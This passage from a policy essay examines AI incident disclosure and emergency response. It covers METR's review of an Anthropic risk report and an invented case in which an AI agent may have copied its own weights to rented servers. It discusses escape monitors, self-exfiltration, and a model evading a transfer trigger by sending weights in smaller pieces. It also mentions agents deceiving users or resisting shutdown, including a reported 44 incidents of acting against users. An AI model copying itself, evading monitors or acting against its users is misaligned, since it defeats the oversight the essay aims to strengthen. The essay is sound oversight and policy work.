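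Amodei didn't have to give a figure, and if he had refused, the plaintiffs would have had one fewer quotation. Lawyers may therefore advise executives to give fewer interviews, and safety teams to publish no more than the law requires. The Anthropic filing is different, because a company selling shares to the public must describe serious risks or face claims from investors. Cautious companies can be sued too. In September 2026 an antitrust case based on subscribers' interests alleged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business had illegally agreed to slow AI development, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Plaintiffs in a case like that might quote an executive who publicly urged the industry to slow down.

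Staying silent also carries legal risk, however. Plaintiffs can usually obtain a company's internal documents, and a company that warned its own staff but not the public looks worse than one that warned everybody. American courts found the tobacco companies liable for fraud partly because their private research contradicted their public statements. A silent company could avoid this risk only by never learning about the danger, which would be the worst result for everyone else.

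The best evidence on whether frankness brings more lawsuits comes from medicine. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation where the hospital was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new lawsuits then fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient visits. Claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan too, and the offers of money may have mattered more than the frankness. Compensation would also be unlikely to satisfy non-profits that want to stop a technology.

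### An outside check on Anthropic's August report

Enforcing a ban on misleading statements requires comparing what a company said with what it knew. In autumn 2026, METR was able to make that comparison for part of Anthropic's August risk report.

In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". News outlets such as Benzinga, in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), reported this to investors. METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more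 informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was true by Anthropic's best estimate, and the company's belief that this estimate was probably too high would help it argue that it acted in good faith. Most readers would still have imagined a figure well below 1.97. A forecaster who expects winds of 98 km/h but says only that they will stay under 100 misleads people in the same way.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for faster research. Five days later, Anthropic wrote in its share-sale filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed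 in current ones.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a review in which METR had unusual access to Anthropic. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline requests for data and redact anything that was not public.

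Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the missing material included analysis of what might slow the acceleration. Readers therefore know that METR thinks further acceleration is possible but can't check one of the main reasons. METR could still disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed another section of the same report in October, Anthropic could have blocked publication altogether.

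In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small, loosely worded staff survey.

SB 53 lets a company redact trade secrets or security details from the documents the law requires, but the company has to describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. The attorney general could later compare the two versions. METR's assessment is its own document, so its agreement with Anthropic, rather than this rule, determines what the public sees. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the proposal.

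Even this check was slow, as METR published its findings about the July models in November, sixteen weeks later. An evaluator could catch a misleading statement during an incident only if it already had access to the records when the incident began.

### One holding statement, tested

A *holding statement* is a short message that a company issues while it is still finding out what happened. Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking skills on computers that should be offline. On Monday its staff discover that the computers have been connected to the internet since March. By Tuesday evening they have checked a random 1,000 of the 20,000 test records and found one in which the model logged in to another company's server. That company hasn't answered their messages. The press office proposes this holding statement: "We have no evidence that the model caused harm outside the test."

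The sentence is literally true if "harm" means confirmed damage. But most readers would count a break-in as harm and want to know about it, and they would take "no evidence" to mean that the staff had finished looking. Finding one case in 1,000 random records suggests about 19 more among the 19,000 unread ones, and 50 would not be surprising.

The sentence would be fair if staff had searched all the records and connection logs, found that the model had never reached an outside system, and had some assurance that the search could find such cases. Anthropic's first search in July missed a batch of tests that contained a fourth incident. The sentence would still be true without any checks, but it would then be uninformative.

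| Law | What a court would ask | The draft statement |
|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | Did the developer materially mislead people about catastrophic risk, without good faith or reasonable grounds? | Probably not covered, because one login is far below the threshold. It might be if the company used the sentence to show that it can control its models, and the exception would then be hard to claim. |
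| **New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027** | The same | The same |
| **Consumer-protection law** | Would the statement mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices? | Probably yes, for customers who give the same model access to the internet. |
| **Securities law** | Did the company knowingly or recklessly leave out something that investors would consider important? | Possibly. One small break-in might not matter to investors, but 20 might. |
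| **UK candour bill** | Did a public official dishonestly mislead people in a seriously improper way? | Not applicable to a company. An official who knew of the login and hid it could be at risk. |

The two laws written for advanced AI are the least likely to cover the draft, because they apply only to catastrophes. Consumer law fits best, but a regulator would probably act months later. The company whose server the model entered needs to know that night.

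A better statement would be: "On Monday we found that computers we use to test our models had been connected to the internet by mistake. We have checked 1,000 of 20,000 test records. In one, a model logged in to another company's server without permission. We don't yet know whether it took or changed anything, and we expect to find more cases. We have stopped these tests and will publish the full count on Friday. If you see logins from the addresses listed below, please cut off access and call us."

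The company's lawyers will notice two admissions, "by mistake" and "without permission". Stopping the tests carries less legal risk, because American courts generally don't allow a later safety measure as proof of earlier negligence. That protection doesn't usually cover what a company says about the cause. The lawyers could reasonably replace "by mistake" with "we are still finding out why", since on Tuesday nobody knows who left the connection open. Not mentioning the login would do little to protect the company in court, because a plaintiff could obtain the test records anyway. Customers could then claim that the company had misled them, and the server's owner would not know to check it.

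## Dividing responsibility between researchers, developers and regulators

A developer usually loses little by stopping a faulty test. It loses far more by switching off a model that customers pay for, and it usually also judges how dangerous that model is. Alternatively, a regulator can decide whether to switch the model off, an independent panel can estimate the danger, or all parties can agree in advance which signs will trigger which action. Working through an invented emergency helps to compare these arrangements.

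### A model that may have copied itself

Suppose at 02:00 on a Saturday, a developer's monitoring software flags an AI agent, a program that uses the company's main model to carry out tasks on its own. The agent has rented servers from a cloud company abroad and sent them about a terabyte of encrypted data. The data may be a customer's backup, or it may be the model's weights, in which case the model has copied itself to servers the developer doesn't control.

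The cloud company could delete a single copy at a known address. But the original is still working for thousands of customers and could make more copies. Suppose that by 14:00 there would be too many copies to find unless someone switches off the original before then.

By 05:00 the developer's engineers put the chance that the model is copying itself, and will cause serious harm if it stays on, at 1%. The other figures are invented too:

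- Switching the model off for the weekend costs the developer $20 million in refunds and lost sales.
- If the copies spread, the public as a whole, including the developer, loses $5 billion.
- The developer's own share of that loss is $500 million, from lawsuits and lost customers.

The cost-loss rule, cost divided by preventable loss, gives each side its own threshold for switching off:

Public: 20 / 5,000 = 0.4%

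Developer: 20 / 500 = 4%

At a probability of 1%, leaving the model on costs the public $50 million on average but costs the developer only $5 million. The developer therefore saves money by leaving on a model that the public would want off. Its executives can believe their engineers, report the estimate honestly and still make a choice that is bad for everybody else.

At 1%, the developer would pay up to $5 million for a step that prevented the harm, and the public would want any such step that cost up to $50 million. The two sides disagree only about steps that cost between those amounts. Cutting off the suspicious agent costs almost nothing, so nobody would object to it.

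The $20 million also excludes customers' losses. If hospitals and shops that rely on the model lost another $30 million over the weekend, switching it off would cost $50 million in all and the public's threshold would rise to 1%. Neither choice would then be clearly better. Whoever decides needs to know who depends on the model as well as how dangerous it is.

Real developers don't always calculate this narrowly. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and after the July incidents it paused its riskier training for several weeks. A company may worry more about its reputation than its legal bills, which would raise its loss and lower its threshold. But competition from companies that keep selling has the opposite effect. Outsiders also couldn't check whether these measures matched the danger.

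### Closing the gap between 0.4% and 4%

If courts made the developer pay for all the harm, its loss would be $5 billion and its threshold for switching off the model would fall to 0.4%, the same as the public's. Partial liability would lower the threshold less. If the developer saw a one-in-three chance of having to pay the other $4.5 billion, it would expect a disaster to cost it $2 billion. Its threshold would then be 1%, so it would still leave the model on at a probability of 0.5%, which is above the public's threshold.

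A company can't lose more than it owns, so a developer worth $1 billion would have a threshold of 2% however large the damages were. Victims would also have to prove, perhaps years later, that an escaped copy had harmed them. It is still uncertain how well legal measures prevent such harm, so Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) questioned 24 American experts for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*.

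A penalty for failing to act can be much smaller than liability for harm. By leaving the model on, the developer saves $20 million but risks losing $500 million. If the probability of that loss is 0.4%, the average loss is $2 million, so the developer comes out $18 million ahead on average. This gain shrinks as the probability rises. A penalty of just over $18 million, if it were certain to be imposed, would therefore have the same effect on this decision as $5 billion of liability.

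Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes that companies post bonds and forfeit them if they don't act when a trigger they have declared occurs. If the regulator caught only one failure in ten, the bond would need to exceed $180 million. The regulator would also have to show that the trigger had occurred, which is easy if the trigger is a terabyte of unexplained data but hard if it is an engineer's private belief that the chance was 0.5%.

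The other solution is to let a regulator decide. A regulator who compares 1% with the public's threshold will order the developer to switch the model off, whatever the developer stands to lose. But the developer then has a reason to report 0.3%. If the true probability is 1%, a false report saves it $15 million on average. If the regulator detected one false report in ten, the fine would have to exceed $150 million to deter it, while California's current maximum is $1 million.

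### The same Saturday under four arrangements

The times in this comparison are invented, and they assume that people answer their phones.

If the developer estimates the danger and decides alone, its engineers have the logs within minutes and an estimate by 05:00. The executives leave the model on, block the agent and ask the cloud company to freeze the rented servers. In 99 cases out of 100 no disaster follows, and people outside the company may never hear about it. In the remaining case, the copies have spread by 14:00 and the developer has to announce a disaster. No other group could switch the model off faster, because the staff with the evidence also control the switch. But outsiders learn mainly about the decisions that end in disaster, so they can't tell whether the company has been taking 1% risks or 10% risks.

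If the developer estimates the risk and a regulator decides whether to shut down the model, the developer sends its estimate to the regulator's duty officer at 05:00. By 06:00 the officer has reached the official who can order a shutdown. The official gives hospitals until 07:30 to move to their backup systems, and then the model is shut down. This works only if someone with authority is on duty at weekends, and no US regulator clearly has the power to give such an order today. A regulator that can't see the logs can't challenge an estimate that is too low. Officials may also order shutdowns too readily, because the public will blame them for a disaster but they don't pay the $20 million a shutdown costs. They may order one when the chance of disaster is 0.1% and the expected harm is only $5 million. A developer that expects this will be slower to call the regulator.

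If an independent panel estimates the risk and a regulator decides what to do, the developer calls the panel's duty member at 02:30. The five members already have accounts on the developer's systems and have signed confidentiality agreements. By 08:00 three of them put the chance at 0.5%, one at 2% and one at 4%. The average is 1.5%, but the official doesn't need it, because all five figures are above 0.4%. The model is shut down at 09:00, an hour and a half later than it would have been if the regulator had used an honest estimate from the developer.

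The panel needs to have its access agreed before an incident, because negotiations can take weeks. On 30 July Anthropic said it was in talks with METR about reviewing its incidents. On 31 August it was still planning the review, and in September it announced a signed agreement. The terms can also leave out important events. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR could study about 1,300 records of agents' work, but a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure was outside its scope. A panel tracing an escaped model needs access to every system the model reached.

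Standing access is feasible, though. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. According to The Decoder, the assessment documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The assessment was a pilot without an emergency deadline, but a panel could use similar agreements.

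If the parties have agreed on triggers in advance, they can take the first steps without estimating anything. Suppose the plan covers any unexplained transfer of more than 100 gigabytes to an unfamiliar address, and software detects one at 02:00 and cuts off the agent. Nobody can explain the transfer by 03:00, so the model is switched off and customers receive a prepared notice. The engineers investigate while the model is off.

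Anthropic has used a simpler trigger in its tests since August 2026. When a monitor detects an attempt to escape, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company found that its live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its earlier incidents, but it already knew what to look for in those cases. People can also undermine a trigger. Anthropic found that its staff had dismissed some correct automatic warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. An engineer who has seen 50 harmless backups set off the alarm may not look closely at the next one.

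False alarms also limit how drastic an automatic step can be. At a threshold of 0.4%, the public would accept 249 needless shutdowns to prevent one disaster, but no developer would stay in business with that many. The first automatic step should therefore be cheap. If cutting off one agent costs $10,000 and would prevent the whole loss, it is worth doing even when the probability of disaster is one in 500,000.

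Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends automatic "circuit-breakers" for accidents, such as AI systems driving each other out of control faster than people can intervene, because breaking the connection ends them. For a model that is deliberately evading control, he recommends increasingly severe steps that people authorise, because such a model can adapt. At 02:00 on the Saturday in the invented scenario, nobody knows which kind of event this is, and a model trying to escape could send its weights in 90-gigabyte pieces.

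| | Developer alone | Developer estimates, regulator decides | Panel estimates, regulator decides | Agreed triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who holds the evidence** | The developer | The developer, which chooses what to send | The developer, but the panel can search it | The developer's monitoring software, with logs for the regulator |
| **Who pays for a shutdown** | The developer and its customers | The same, unless the state compensates them | The same | The same, on terms they accepted beforehand |
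| **Who tells the public** | The developer | The regulator | The panel gives the estimate and the regulator the decision | The developer, with a prepared notice |
| **Who may be liable** | The developer | The developer, for the harm and for a false estimate | The developer, and panel members who lack immunity or indemnity | The developer, especially if it ignores a trigger |
| **When the model goes off** | It stays on | 07:30 | 09:00 | 03:00 |
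| **Typical failure** | The developer counts only its own losses | The estimate is too low | The panel has no access, or gets it too late | The sign is missing, or staff ignore it |

### Preparing before the emergency

Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies that rent out computing power could suspend a runaway model's access to hardware. In the hypothetical Saturday incident, a night-shift worker at the cloud company would get a call from a stranger asking them to freeze a paying customer's servers. The worker would need to know that the caller is genuine and that their employer will support the decision.

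Mengesha's main proposal, the Scenario Response Registry, would help divide responsibility. An independent panel with rotating members would write emergency scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would then each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. For example, it might find that the developer's plan relies on the cloud company freezing servers within half an hour, while the cloud company's plan requires a court order first.

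Mengesha argues that companies prepare too little for the same reason that the invented developer leaves its model on: they bear the costs of preparing, while the benefits are spread across society. Mengesha also cites experiments in which groups had to pay jointly to prevent a catastrophe, and cooperation collapsed when they didn't know how much would be enough. A registry would at least show each company what the others intended to do.

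Nobody has tested the registry, and Mengesha acknowledges that companies might file impressive plans that they couldn't or wouldn't carry out. Surprise drills, especially at weekends, would expose some of these. Governments could reward good plans with lighter regulation or access to public computing power, but this would encourage companies to make their plans look good on paper. Bonds are a better incentive because they depend on what a company does in an emergency. The minimum version needs only scenarios, willing participants, regular exercises and a body to review the plans, so one country could start without waiting for an international agreement.

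A registry is of little use if nobody knows which government office should respond. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance. This is part of a method that armed forces and emergency planners already use. Planners imagine many different disasters and ask what a government would have to be able to do in each, rather than predicting the most likely one. One of the paper's examples, in which an unreleased model copies itself to rented servers, is close to the invented incident.

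The researchers collected 28 scenarios in four groups: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attacks and AI-enabled cyberattacks. They chose scenarios that differed as much as possible, including both intended and unintended harm. They then listed 65 things a government might do, such as containing a model already in use, and asked whether each would help, whether officials could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it.

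They have so far rated only 13 of the 65, with at most two raters each, and call the results illustrative. Officials could improvise only one of the 13 in most scenarios. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so lacking any one of them could make the whole response fail.

The ratings also show the limits of naming a lead institution. Coordination between institutions helped in most scenarios and ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities. But when the researchers counted only actions that would change the outcome, coordination qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a model in use. In the hypothetical Saturday incident, a lead institution would save the duty officer an hour of phone calls, but without the power to order a shutdown, it might not help in any other way.

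Responding to emergencies that cross borders also requires contacts abroad. In a March 2026 report, Chatham House, a policy institute in London, recommended building on channels between technical experts, which helped governments respond to WannaCry, a 2017 cyberattack that disrupted British hospitals. If the British and American AI institutes already know their counterparts in the country where the rented servers are, they can ask for help before diplomats are available. But those counterparts may have no power over a private cloud company.

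Chatham House also wants emergency powers that take effect when agreed conditions occur, with limits set by the courts. It wants the AI institutes to become public authorities on technical questions, and they have the staff and the access to developers to do this. But an institute that both estimated the danger and ordered a shutdown would repeat the mix of roles that caused trouble at L'Aquila. It also couldn't judge its own accidents impartially, as the British institute's July tests show.

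Safety researchers can prepare too, but existing advice to them is mostly about the aftermath of an incident. The blogger gabsherm argues in *The Pre-Positioning Problem* that laws passed after a crisis come from proposals written beforehand and from people legislators already trusted. For example, the 2008 US bank rescue grew largely out of a three-page plan that the Treasury had drafted months earlier. gabsherm therefore advises researchers to get to know legislative staff and keep short proposals ready.

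The same preparation would help a researcher get a call at 03:00, since people in an emergency phone those they know. But if an adviser spends the emergency promoting a bill, officials have a reason to doubt the adviser's estimate. Researchers could avoid this by agreeing beforehand who will advise and who will campaign. gabsherm also notes that the US government dissolved advisory bodies, including one in the middle of an investigation, so a standing panel would be safer if a law established it.

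### Speed, secrecy and divided loyalties

Involving outsiders takes time, and Gruetzemacher warns that some losses of control could happen faster than people can decide anything. If the copies had spread by 02:10, only the automatic cut-off could have helped. This is a good reason to let software take minor, reversible steps, but not to leave the more disruptive ones to the developer. The invented panel needed until 08:00, six hours before the 14:00 deadline. In case the regulator is slow, the parties could agree that the model will be switched off at 10:00 unless the regulator decides otherwise. For a model that hospitals can't do without, they might agree to keep it running unless the regulator orders a shutdown.

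Developers also have secrets to protect, including security details that would help attackers, but not everyone needs the same information. The panel needs the logs, the regulator needs the estimate and the reasons for it, and the public needs to know how serious the danger is and what to do. Publishing conclusions without most of the evidence, as METR had to do in its review of Anthropic's research, would be tolerable for a weekend if the full evidence came out later, but it is a poor permanent arrangement.

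The experts may not be independent, because many of the people who understand these models best work for developers, used to, or hope to. Suppose that the members of the invented panel who gave 2% and 4% both reported 0.1% instead, to avoid upsetting a future employer. The average would fall from 1.5% to 0.34%, just below the public's threshold. An official who saw all five figures would see that three were still above it. Showing each member's figure and interests is therefore a better protection than publishing an average. Paying members through a levy on all developers would also help, as long as their pay didn't depend on what they found.

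Plans can also prepare people for the wrong event. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that the preparations didn't anticipate a virus that spread through people without symptoms. In the US, 12 of the 15 official disaster scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of what the government should be able to do. Choosing scenarios that differ widely from one another reduces this problem, although planners can still miss the one that happens.

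Triggers are especially likely to fail when something unexpected happens. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including deception and attempts to avoid being shut down. These are worth watching for, but engineers may disagree about whether a model has been deceptive, which is harder to judge than the size of a file transfer. However, clearer signs are also more likely to miss unusual events.

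The law may not cover the event either, because most reporting duties begin only after harm. Gomez and colleagues would escalate earlier if there is little time to act, no single organisation can see both the cause and the harm, and severe harm is highly likely without action. The invented incident meets the first two conditions but not the third, because the probability of harm is only 1%. With a possible loss of $5 billion, a 1% probability is still enough to justify a shutdown. A plan should therefore name a person who can act even when no trigger has been met.

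For an incident like this one, the arrangements work best together. Software should cut off the agent at once, a standing panel should estimate the danger, and a regulator should decide on the shutdown, with a default decision that applies if the regulator is late. The developer would still be liable for the harm, which would give it a reason to prevent future incidents.

### A role agreement to settle before the first call

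Until governments set up something like this, a developer or a ministry may simply phone a researcher for advice. At L'Aquila, a one-page agreement signed before the meeting would have settled how officials could use the scientists' advice.

Some of its terms are already in use. When METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in March, it promised to publish an updated review if changes to the public version affected its opinions. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that they had made small wording changes after Anthropic commented on a draft.

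The best time to sign the agreement is months before an emergency. An adviser who gets a call without one in place can email the agreement and start work while the caller reads it. If the caller refuses to sign, the adviser may still decide to help because people could be in danger, but should put every estimate in writing and keep a copy. The wording below is a starting point for a lawyer, and the details in brackets would change from case to case.

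A developer or regulator that asks a researcher for advice during an AI incident should agree with them who is responsible for what. The researcher estimates how likely it is that the model has copied itself and will cause serious harm within a set period if the organisation takes no further action, and a named person decides whether to switch it off. The organisation provides the logs and access to staff who understand them, and the researcher lists anything they requested but did not receive. The researcher gives a range of probabilities, the main reasons and what would change their mind, confirms any phone advice in writing within an hour, and updates the estimate at agreed times. If several researchers advise, the decision-maker sees each person's figure and reasons, not an average or majority view. A named person announces the decision, and the organisation publishes the estimate in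 full by an agreed deadline, or the researcher may do so. The organisation may remove details that would help an attacker or reveal trade secrets, but the researcher may say that it removed them and whether they affected the conclusion. Neither side delays a warning to people in danger. If anyone misstates the estimate, the researcher tells a named contact, who corrects it through the same channel by an agreed deadline. If that does not happen, the researcher may correct it publicly. The organisation pays the researcher's legal costs, including the cost of defending a prosecution, and any damages that result from honest advice, even if a court finds the researcher negligent. This cover continues after the work ends but excludes deliberate dishonesty.
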